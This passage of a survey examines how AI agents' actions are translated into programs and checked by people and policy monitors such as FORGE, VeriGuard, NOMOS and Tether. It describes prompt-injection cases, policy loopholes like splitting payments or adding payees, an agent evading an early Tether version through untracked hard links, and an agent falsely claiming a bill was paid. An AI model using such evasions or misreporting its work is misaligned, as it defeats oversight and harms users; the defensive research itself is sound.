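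The method suits software that edits files, because ANIS can try an operation on a copy and throw the copy away. Nobody could discover how a bank's `pay` function behaves by calling it repeatedly on a live account. The bank would have to provide a test system or publish the function. Bechard and colleagues urge companies that run online platforms to make everything a user can do on the screen available through the API as well. Missing commands in desktop applications are therefore largely an engineering problem, and perhaps a day's computing will solve much of it. Filling the gaps in online services also requires the operator's cooperation.

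### Agents that use both

Not every application has a full set of commands, so an agent can use programs where they exist and the screen where they don't. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave the main agent code and file access but no mouse, and let it hand visual jobs to a helper that works from screenshots. They argue that a screenshot leaves out things the task depends on. For example, a spreadsheet cell can display the same total whether it holds a formula or a typed number, but an agent can use code to check immediately which it is.

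On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available credit using screenshots alone, 45.9% using code alone, and 61.6% with the combined system. It fully completed 26.9% of the tasks with the combined system, up from 20.6% with screenshots alone. The main agent called the screenshot helper on only 28 of the 108 tasks, in 1.1% of its steps. These figures understate how much it relied on interfaces, because a separate helper handled web pages by clicking named elements. A post about *StateAct* reports uneven gains on other benchmarks, from 69.0% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld but only from 80.9% to 81.9% on OSWorld-Verified.

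*CUA-Universe* (2026) also found that a GUI agent trained in the paper's environment solved more OSWorld tasks once it could use a command line, a net gain of 41 out of 244. These tasks did not include any about the operating system or any spanning several applications.

Giving an agent both a browser and a terminal helps only if it chooses well between them. On the 330 ServiceNow tasks, Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. An agent that always chose the right one would have scored 89.1%. With both, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 83.0%, a few points better than with either alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better with both than with one.

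Sonnet also made 82% of its calls through the browser, although it had been instructed to prefer the terminal for work on data. If only terminal calls had been checked, most of the agent's actions would have run unchecked, even without any attack or ill intent. An operator who relies on checked programs has to decide when the agent may use the screen, rather than leave that choice to the model.

### What remains in favour of programs

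With success rates this close, the case for programs depends mainly on cost, speed and being able to check them. Averaged over all 729 tasks, Bechard and colleagues' browser agents cost between two and eight times as much per task as their terminal agents, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues spent about $7.80 per task, compared with about $72 for the same model working from screenshots. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, the best command-line agent took about three minutes per task, and the best GUI agent took more than seven and a half.

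The advantage in checking doesn't depend on these scores, but the scores don't show that agents can gain it without performing worse. Most of the programs that did well would be hard to check. The terminal agents wrote whatever shell commands they liked, the phone agents could query databases directly, and Yang and colleagues' main agent ran ordinary Python. Agents limited to a fixed set of operations were often the weakest until someone gave them better operations. The results with the repaired commands and the general API tool suggest that a restricted language could recover most of that loss if it offered enough operations. However, neither experiment enforced a policy, which can cause agents to fail more tasks.

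## Turning a request into a program that means the same

An agent can mistranslate a request even when the language has all the right operations, and a check against the policy will usually miss the error. Researchers have studied this kind of translation for more than fifty years, mostly with questions put to databases. Their work gives a fair idea of how often the translation is wrong and whether people notice.

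### From sentences to formal expressions

Semantic parsing is the translation of a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, use the question "How old is the youngest person", which in SQL, the standard language for database queries, becomes:

```
SELECT MIN(age) FROM people
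```

Early semantic parsers relied on hand-written grammars. One such parser, LUNAR, answered geologists' questions about moon rocks in the early 1970s. Later systems learned from sentences paired with queries, and large language models can now translate sentences into queries after seeing a few examples or none.

Virtual assistants needed a language for actions as well as questions, so a group at Stanford designed ThingTalk in the late 2010s. A ThingTalk program connects an event to wait for, some data to fetch and an action to take, so it can express "when Hartley emails an invoice, add it to my spreadsheet". In *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (2020), Andreas and colleagues extended the idea to conversations. Their agent turns each thing the user says into a program that adds to a graph of earlier computations. If the user asks for the September invoice and then says "no,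 August", the agent writes a short program that repeats the earlier computation with a different month.

Action programs are the same kind of object, but a mistake in one is often harder to undo than a wrong answer from a database.

### Several readings of one request

The user asked the agent to pay Hartley's September invoice "if it is under £500". Suppose the bill is £450 plus £90 in value added tax (VAT), which makes £540. The agent might write this, where `total` includes the tax:

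```
if invoice.total < 500:
    pay(payee=address_book("Hartley Plumbing"), amount=invoice.total)
```

Or it might write this, where `net` is the price before tax:

```
if invoice.net < 500:
    pay(payee=address_book("Hartley Plumbing"), amount=invoice.net * 1.2)
```

The first program pays nothing and the second pays £540. A householder would probably mean the first, but a business that reclaims its VAT might well mean the second.

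Suppose the policy allows payments only to people in the address book and requires confirmation for payments of £1,000 or more. Both programs parse, use the right types and pay the right plumber, and neither can pay £600 or more. Both therefore pass every check, though only one does what the user meant. If the policy required confirmation for £500 or more, the checker would reject the second program, but only because the rule and the request happened to contain the same number.

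The two programs give different results only for bills between £416.67 and £500 before tax. If Hartley usually charges around £200, the user could run the wrong one for a year without noticing.

The word "September" can also be ambiguous. Suppose Hartley sent a bill for £210 on 4 September and another for £310 on 28 September, both including tax. An agent that pays the latest bill sends £310. One that pays each bill under £500 sends £520, and one that pays only if the total is under £500 sends nothing.

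The result depends on how the developer defined `find_invoice` to handle two matches. If the function returns the most recent one, the agent pays £310 and the user may never learn that there was a choice. If it stops with an error, the agent has to ask the user. Language designers can therefore expose some ambiguities, but not the one about tax, because `net` and `total` both exist and each has exactly one value.

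### How researchers score translations

The usual measure for SQL is execution accuracy. Each test question comes with a database and a reference query that a person wrote. As Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *SpotIt*, the scoring script runs the generated query *P* and the reference query *Q* on the test database *D*, and the answer counts as correct if

*P*(*D*) and *Q*(*D*) contain the same rows.

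This is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, since there are many ways to write the same query. But *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out that two queries can return the same rows from one database and still mean different things. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a generated query that lacked the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates, but passed because the test database happened to have none. Similarly, the two tax programs would pass as equivalent if they were tested only on £200 bills.

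Klopfenstein and colleagues built SpotIt, a tool that looks for a database on which two queries return different results. It writes a logical formula that can be true only if such a database exists, then gives the formula to an automatic solver. If one query selects every `id` above 1 and the other every `id` above 2, the solver finds a table with a single row whose `id` is 2. Such a table proves that the queries are not equivalent, but the search covers only small tables, so it can't prove that they are. On BIRD, a widely used test, the accuracy of ten systems fell by 11.3% to 14.2% under this stricter comparison.

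The reference query was the wrong one surprisingly often. One BIRD question asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query was meant to exclude two codes for normal results but excluded only one. It still returned the right birthday because of which patients happened to be in the database.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had SQL experts audit two tests. They found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8% of the 121 examples from Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public. They counted ambiguous questions as errors, so not all of these references were plainly wrong, but some were, including one that gave a latitude and a longitude in the wrong order. When the experts corrected 100 BIRD questions and rescored 16 systems, the system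 CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, so published scores can be too low as well as too high.

This makes the results on hard tests difficult to interpret. XLANG Lab's Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions about databases with hundreds of columns each, and the top score on its leaderboard is 90.31. The lab has updated the reference queries since Jin and Zhu audited them, so the error rate may be lower now.

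Scores are far lower when the meaning of a question depends on a company's own documents. *EntSQL* (2026) has 1,066 such questions in English, and the best system that had to work from the full documents averaged 15.9%. The models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may do better. Agents could realistically face the same difficulty. Whether "under £500" includes tax may depend on a paragraph in the firm's purchasing manual, which the agent has to find and recognise as relevant.

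### Choices that models make without telling the user

Many requests have more than one reasonable translation. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, give the example of a request for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. The average of the two daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average rental period is $1.50. They gave the request to two of Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and to the Luna and Sol versions of OpenAI's GPT-6. All four calculated the average of the daily prices. Two mentioned the choice, and only Sonnet also supplied the other query.

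Choices like this can greatly change a result. Xu and colleagues recall an influential study that reported slower growth in countries with high public debt. The study first averaged growth within each country, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. Counting each year equally and correcting some errors in the data raised the growth figure for the high-debt group from −0.1% to 2.2% a year.

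Xu and colleagues tested whether models can't compute the second reading or just don't report it. They wrote 204 sets of three requests, worded the same except that one leaves the choice open and the other two each specify a different reading. The four models returned both readings for the open request in 15% to 58% of the sets where they could compute both on request. When a model left a reading out, it could compute that reading 72% to 94% of the time if asked for it directly. So most of the failures were failures to report a reading the model could compute, and a model that is better at writing SQL wouldn't necessarily do better here.

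Benchmarks give developers little reason to make models point out ambiguous requests, because a model that guesses which reading the benchmark's author chose scores as well as one that points out the choice. On 79 BIRD questions with two valid readings, the models' accuracy rose from 25% to 57% when either reading counted as correct.

Xu and colleagues built a system that first decides whether a request is ambiguous and, if it is, answers each interpretation in a separate call. Compared with giving a single answer, this increased the share of ambiguous requests that had every interpretation answered by 29 to 63 percentage points, and answers to clear requests were no less precise. An agent that pays bills can't act on every interpretation, since it can't both pay a bill and leave it unpaid, but it can write a program for each one and show the user where the programs differ before running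 any of them.

An agent can instead ask the user, but agents have tended to ask too little. The tasks in *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) contain about four ambiguities each, but the systems it tested asked for clarification only about once per task. Agents also fail to ask about ambiguities they have already noticed. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) presents a system that keeps a list of open points and makes the agent deal with each one before submitting a query. On one test, the share of silent failures fell modestly, from 10.5% to 8.2%.

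*ABISS* (2026) found that models that answer an ambiguous question without asking for clarification tend to choose the same default reading, and that models ask less often when that default is strong. Running a request several times is therefore an unreliable way to detect ambiguity. If three models all write `invoice.total`, their agreement is weak evidence that the user meant the total.

### Letting people judge results

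Zhong and colleagues designed APEL, a system that lets people who can't read a program choose the right one. A language model first writes many candidate queries for a question. APEL groups those that behave alike, keeps the 16 most common groups, and gives each a probability based on how often the model produced it. To find a small database on which the likely candidates return different results, it generates large random databases, picks the most informative one, and deletes rows as long as the database stays useful. A person then sees the question, the small database and the possible outputs, and picks the correct output.

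One test question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A candidate query listed the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, then kept the names on both lists. This mistake is easy to miss in the code, but it is obvious when the database contains only Alice Jones, who has a dog, and Alice Smith, who has a cat. The query returns "Alice", although neither student has both pets.

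After each answer, APEL updates the probability of every candidate program *s* by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*s* | answer) ∝ *p*(*s*) × *p*(answer | *s*)

The same method would work on the plumber's bill. Suppose the model writes the version with `total` 70% of the time and the version with `net` 30% of the time. APEL would have no use for a bill of £200 or £900, which both programs treat alike. It would show the user a bill of £450 plus £90 tax and ask whether to pay it. APEL initially assumes that people know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random, so with two options they choose correctly 85% of the time. If the user says "pay", the probability of the `net` version becomes

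(0.3 × 0.85) / (0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 0.71.

If the user gives a second answer that points the same way, it rises to about 0.93. APEL stops asking at 0.9.

Zhong and colleagues tested APEL with 11 university students who had never used SQL, on 240 requests from Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0. For each request, the students answered an average of 1.84 questions about databases with around eight rows. The queries APEL selected were correct 75% of the time, as were the reference queries that database experts had written for Spider. The top-ranked candidate from Codex, the language model that wrote the candidate queries, was correct 59% of the time.

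A single student chose the right output only 72% of the time, and APEL did better partly because it combined the answers of two or three people. A user checking their own agent has only their own answers. But the user already knows what they want, while the students had to work out what a stranger's question meant.

APEL can only choose among the candidates it has, which included the correct query for 88% of the questions. On the hardest questions, its accuracy was 47%. Some students found the work boring, and some questions required tedious arithmetic. Others had no right answer to pick, such as how many friends Kyle has when the database contains two people called Kyle.

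### Explaining the program in words

*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) translates the query back into English as numbered steps, such as "Keep the records where month is January". Fixed grammar rules produce the steps, which avoids the risk that a language model describes the intended query instead of the actual one. The user can click on a step to see the data at that point. If a step is wrong, the user edits the English and a model rewrites that part of the query. In one example, the user asked about the first quarter of 2022, but the steps show that the query covers only January and ignores the year.

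Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with two earlier tools in a study of 30 people, half of whom had never used SQL. Of the tasks that participants completed, 85% were correct with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% with the other tools. The model's first query was right in only 48% of the SQLucid tasks, so participants repaired most of the wrong queries, but they still accepted a wrong one in about 15% of the tasks they completed. People with no knowledge of SQL did nearly as well as experts.

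A single sentence would be quicker to read than a list of steps. In *INTELLIEXPLAIN* (2024), Yan, LaToza and Yao tested a system that turns the SQL query back into a question, which the user compares with the original. They recruited beginners and chose only tasks where the model, GPT-3.5, had first written a wrong query. Participants who saw the restated questions ended up with correct SQL 21.9% of the time, compared with 10.3% for those who used an ordinary chatbot. Each group had only ten people.

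The restatements were accurate in all ten cases the researchers examined, but only five revealed the error. In a larger sample, about 52% did. A restated question can reveal a misinterpreted concept, such as when the model counts only winners whose opponents were right-handed although the user asked about all left-handed winners. It can also hide a logical error, because a short sentence leaves out the details of the calculation. For example, "Pay Hartley's September invoice if it is under £500" accurately restates both tax programs. The model writes the restatement with the user's question in its input and instructions to match the question's style, which probably makes it more likely to repeat the ambiguous words.

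A fuller explanation would mention the tax, but readers might not follow it. Half of the participants who used the ordinary chatbot said its line-by-line explanations were too long or complicated.

### Approving commands and plans

Finding mistakes was the participants' only task in these experiments, but agents ask for approval while people are trying to get something else done. The requests are also often poorly presented. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

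Tiring of these prompts is usually called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that human review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

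A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that users trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Users who want fewer prompts have few good options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that the only alternative to approving actions by hand was often an automatic reviewer, itself a language model, over which users had little or no control.

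Better prompts do help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 agent actions each. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. Partway through, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing about that request looks wrong. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the prompt:

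| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The benefit of the summary over the plain log is uncertain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half of the actions in the study were unsafe, a much higher proportion than users would normally meet, so everyday users may be less alert than the volunteers were. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

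An action program could make the auditor case easier to judge, because the same text would contain both the step that copies the invoice rows and the step that sends the file. Someone would still have to read that text, or a machine would have to summarise it.

Asking people to decide in advance doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer after adjustment. They had chosen "ask"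 for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time. An action program may satisfy a policy by asking the user before each payment, but the protection then depends on the user's answer.

People who review an agent's finished work are not reliable either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that controls a web browser and displays its plan, each action and screenshots. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, the participant believed a log that recorded three additions to a food order, although only two items were in the basket.

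Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A further 12 participants found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, but the result is relevant to formal programs because a clear list of requirements and assumptions is much of what they are supposed to provide. Working developers may review less carefully than these participants did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking.

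### Whether the trust has only moved

A sceptic could conclude that formal programs only change what users must trust the model to do, from carrying out their request to translating it correctly into a program. A check on the program, however sound, doesn't show whether that translation is correct. It might even do some harm if people take "passed all checks" to mean "does what I wanted". None of these studies tested that, but the overconfidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed makes it plausible.

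The translator remains a weak point, but a program is a fixed text that exists before anything runs, so its translation can be checked in ways that don't work for clicks. The user can try the program on made-up invoices, as in APEL. Fixed rules can turn it back into English, as in SQLucid. A solver can compare it with another program and find an invoice for which the two give different results. A GUI agent chooses each click only after seeing the screen that the previous click produced, so there is no complete list of clicks to test beforehand.

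With APEL, people who didn't know SQL raised accuracy from 59% to 75%. SQLucid's users started with a model that was right about half the time and completed work that was 85% correct. However, both studies used database queries, which change nothing and produce a result people can inspect. To test a payment program in the same way, someone has to build an imitation bank for it to run against. For programs that send messages or delete files, the user would have to judge a list of effects, which may be harder than judging a table of eight rows.

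Comparing programs also works only if one of them matches what the user meant. Models tend to share their default readings, so generating more programs may just repeat the same guess. It seems better to ask a model what the request leaves open, as Xu and colleagues did, and then write a program for each answer.

Whether this is worth the user's time depends on how often the program will run. If the user pays Hartley every month, two questions about imaginary bills could settle how to handle tax for years. For a single payment, it is easier to wait until the agent has read the invoice and then ask, "Pay £540.00 to Hartley Plumbing, including £90.00 VAT?" The user can answer that at a glance, provided they haven't already been asked dozens of similar questions that day.

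## Writing the rules that actions are checked against

A policy has to work for every payment the agent might attempt, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas working out what a user meant by one request protects only that payment. The policy's author therefore can't check it by trying an example or two.

People who call an agent's actions "verified" may mean any of three things:

- The action obeys the rule.
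- The rule has the properties its author stated, for example that no sequence of actions can send money to a stranger.
- The rule captures what people want.

A machine can verify that an action obeys a rule, and often that the rule has a stated property, but not that the rule is what people want, because what they want isn't in the formal text.

### One rule in words and in Datalog

Suppose Hartley's customer gives the agent this rule: pay only payees on the approved list, and ask me before paying more than £200. In Datalog, a language that researchers first developed for querying databases, it could become:

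```
Deny(a) :- Pays(a, payee, amount), not Approved(payee).
Deny(a) :- Pays(a, payee, amount), amount > 200,
           not UserAgreed(payee, amount).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and each comma means "and". The first rule blocks an action that pays someone who isn't on the list. The second blocks a payment of more than £200 unless the user has agreed to that payee and amount. A monitor intercepts each call, records the relevant facts, and lets the call run only if neither rule applies.

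| Call | On the list? | Above £200? | User agreed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pay("Hartley Plumbing", 180)` | Yes | No | Not needed | Runs |
| `pay("Hartley Plumbing", 480)` | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| The same call after the user says yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Runs |
| `pay("Hartley Plumbing Services", 180)` | No | No | Not needed | Refused |

The last call comes from a forged invoice with a similar name. When the monitor blocks the £480 payment, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then ask the user.

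Even this short policy has gaps. The agent can avoid the question by paying £480 in three instalments of £160. The user's agreement to send Hartley £480 stays on record, so the agent can send the same sum again next week. If the agent has a function for adding payees, it can add a stranger and then pay them. The Datalog is a reasonable translation of the English, and someone could easily approve both without noticing these gaps.

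Missing information can also disable the rules. Suppose the bank renames the amount field, so the monitor can no longer build a `Pays` fact. Neither rule then applies, and every payment goes through. The rule writer can prevent this by listing what the agent may do and refusing everything else, so that a missing fact stops a payment. *NOMOS*, the system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, takes this approach for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

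### Checking that an action obeys the rule

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024) described an early system that checked each proposed action against rules like these and guaranteed that every action it allowed followed them. Some languages build such rules into their types, so the compiler enforces them. Most recent systems for agents still check each call just before it runs, but their rules can refer to much more than the call itself.

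Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, let rules refer to anything that may have influenced an action. Their system is called FORGE, and they first circulated it as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that links each event to the later events that depend on it. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document, opens a confidential file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. This rule blocks the email:

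```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, however many steps back. `HasSecret` works the same way for confidential data. If the agent had read only the supplier's document, this rule would not have blocked the email. Rules can also require that another step happen first. In one case study, a coding agent can't publish its changes until security scans have covered every recent edit.

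In a small test, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent out a secret file in all five attacks. With FORGE it never did, and it still completed all five harmless tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents that must follow a company's written policy. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Refusing an action that breaks policy, such as wrongly cancelling a booking, can help because the action would usually have made the agent fail the task, and after a refusal it can try something else.

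On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success rate on tasks without attacks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and the facts it records are correct. Systems differ in how they get those facts. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the values that the policy code examines. The prompt for the model that writes the policy code gives an example of this step, in which the text mentions "Dona Jhonson" and the extracted values include dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text. With an error like this, the policy code could approve one address while the agent writes to another. *NOMOS* takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so a planted sentence such as "the user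 has approved this transfer" doesn't count as approval.

A shell command's effects are often unclear from its text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and records the operations it requests from the operating system. From this record, Tether infers simpler actions such as reading, copying and uploading. It keeps the command's effects only if the policy allows all of them.

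In Tether's main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because copying the inventory also copied its "sensitive" label.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents and compared Tether with Auto Mode, the reviewer in Anthropic's Claude Code, which is itself a language model:

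| Monitor | Attacks caught (of 344) | Harmless runs stopped (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given the policy text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excluded runs with background processes or database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy by testing it on traces from the benchmarks, so the policy might do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

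Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether stopped, 50 involved editing protected files when the task didn't call for it, and a user might well want to know about those edits. Another 17 involved reading sensitive files, often through a broad search that opened every file in a folder. Because attacks are rare in ordinary use, most of the runs such a monitor stops will be harmless. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, Tether would stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack it caught, given its error rate.

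### Proving that the rule has a stated property

Someone writing a rule can state a property it should have and use software to search for a case that breaks it. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a tool that does this for the Common Expression Language, in which developers write short conditions for policies. The tool translates a condition into logic and gives it to Z3, a solver that looks for inputs that violate the property.

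In one example, a policy should refuse any workload that has neither approval nor an administrator's backing. Its first condition admits privileged workloads to production before checking for approval, so the solver finds a request that the policy should refuse but allows. If the answer depends on a function the solver can't interpret, the tool reports an inconclusive result.

The tool can also compare an old rule with a rewritten one. Suppose someone shortens the payment rule to this:

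```
approved && amount <= 200 || user_agreed
```

The language applies "and" before "or", so the short version lets the agent pay a stranger whenever the user has agreed. The original rule blocks that payment. A solver would return the combination `approved = false, user_agreed = true`, which ordinary tests could easily leave out.

Such a check covers one decision, but adding a stranger to the list and then paying them takes two. Sistla and colleagues prove properties of whole sequences. Write exec(*S*₀, *ā*) for the state that results when the agent starts in state *S*₀ and takes the sequence of allowed actions *ā*. They prove that

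for every sequence *ā*, Bad(exec(*S*₀, *ā*)) is false.

The proof is by induction, so it works for sequences of any length. For the payment rule, let a state be bad if money has gone to someone who wasn't on the user's original list. No money has moved at the start. Each allowed payment goes to someone on the current list, which is safe as long as the current list is still the original one. But if the agent may call `add_payee`, the list can change, and there is a counterexample with two steps:

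```
add_payee("Mallory Ltd")
pay("Mallory Ltd", 180)
```

If the policy forbids the agent to add payees, every allowed action leaves the list as it was and the proof succeeds.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of a policy with 24 rules. One is that secret data never enters the text the agent works from if the agent starts without any. Another is that the agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. A language model writes the proofs, and Lean, a proof checker, rejects any that contain a mistake, so nobody has to trust the model.

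The proofs cover only the actions that Tether infers, and Tether can miss something. When Sistla and colleagues told an agent to get around an early version of Tether, it succeeded 40% of the time, helped by gaps such as untracked hard links (extra names for the same file). By the third version, the agent no longer succeeded.

Miculicich and colleagues prove something narrower. A language model writes the policy as Python code, along with a contract of the form

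{pre} *p* {post},

which means that if the condition "pre" holds when program *p* starts, "post" holds when it finishes. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the code meets the contract. If it can't, the model revises its work and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. But the model could misread "more than £200" as a limit on the day's total and make that mistake in both the code and the contract, and the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues therefore rely on the user to check by hand that the contract matches what they meant.

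VeriGuard reduced attack success to zero for all four models on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, and made no mistakes in a test of who may see which hospital records. In a test of rules for web tasks, it was right 95% to 97% of the time, and most of its errors were refusing permitted actions.

The proofs' contribution is less clear. Miculicich and colleagues report that successful attacks had fallen to zero before they added the verification step. A language model that judged each action without any policy code also stopped every attack, but agents completed fewer tasks with that judge (40.2%) than with policy code (63.3%) when both used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

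Some faulty rules don't work, and simpler checks can find many of them. *NOMOS* has a language model extract candidate rules from a written policy five times and keeps those that appear in a majority of the attempts. One shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

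Structural defects like this affected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for the shop. With all the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work. Comparing each rule with the names of the available tools and their arguments was enough to find the defects, without a solver or prover.

### Whether the rule captures what people want

Rules that pass all these checks can still be wrong, even when they come from a clear written policy. In an early trial of NOMOS, a phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model produced a rule that passed every structural check but refused payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should send one. The developers found the error by testing the rule on recorded runs in which an agent had succeeded without any gate. The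 rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs.

Replaying didn't catch a milder error in the airline rules. The airline doesn't let passengers modify basic economy flights, but it lets them upgrade the cabin on the same flights. Its booking software uses one function for both changes, and the compiled rule blocked both. A rule in the hand-written set that the developers used as an independent check had the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it.

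Sometimes the written policy has more than one reasonable reading. The airline's agent must list the details of a change and get a "yes" before making it. If the agent lists three changes and the customer says yes once, it isn't clear whether that covers all three. An agent with no gate broke the policy in 66.3% of the changes it made when each change needed its own yes, and in 36.8% when one yes covered the whole list. With the gate, the figure was 2.6% on either reading. The gate therefore helps whichever reading is right, but someone still has to choose one before it can run.

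Rules against attacks can also block actions that users want. In one AgentDojo case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file contains a planted instruction to send money to another account. When the agent tries to send $50 there, the NOMOS gate blocks the payment because the rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. Without an attack, the same rule blocks payment of the genuine bill, because its account number also appears only in the file.

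How much this matters depends on the work. With the NOMOS gate, the share of ordinary banking tasks that an agent completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the team-chat tests it fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, and few people would use a chat assistant that failed that often, even if it stopped every attack. The drop was larger there because users often ask the agent to open a link or message someone it has only read about.

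Better tools may make policies faster to write, but people will probably still have to revise those policies after seeing which actions they block. Sistla and colleagues say that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written policies into Datalog, then check that every requirement has a matching rule and vice versa. They say the translation has no formal guarantee.

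| System | Does the action obey the rule? | Which properties of the rule are established? | What still needs judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | Yes, if it intercepts every action and records correct facts | Checks can expose contradictions and redundant rules | Whether the Datalog matches the written policy |
| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | Only if a model fills in the values correctly | The policy code meets its contract | Whether the contract matches what the user meant |
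| *NOMOS* | Yes, for calls that pass through its gate | Each rule is free of certain structural defects | Whether each rule matches its source sentence |
| Tether (Sistla and colleagues) | Yes, for effects it can trace | Seven properties, for sequences of any length | The choice of properties, labels and exceptions |
| Common Expression Language checks (Google) | Outside their scope | Stated properties of a single decision | The choice of properties |

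### Harm that breaks no rule

Suppose the policy lets the agent email the customer's accountant, and the agent writes that it has paid Hartley when it hasn't. The recipient is permitted and the message contains no secret, so the email goes out. A monitor could compare the claim with the bank's records, but it would first have to work out what the email claimed, which takes a person or a language model.

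The same gap appeared in tests. In AgentDojo's travel tasks, 5 of 140 attacks succeeded despite the NOMOS gate, and in four of them the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular place to the user. The agent did so in its reply, which involved no tool call that the gate could refuse. The few attacks that succeeded against FORGE also worked through the agent's final reply. In another test of NOMOS, a user asked an agent to email a certain address, and a planted instruction got it to send the user's passport and card numbers to that address too. The gate allowed this because the policy prohibited sending such details only to addresses the user hadn't named.

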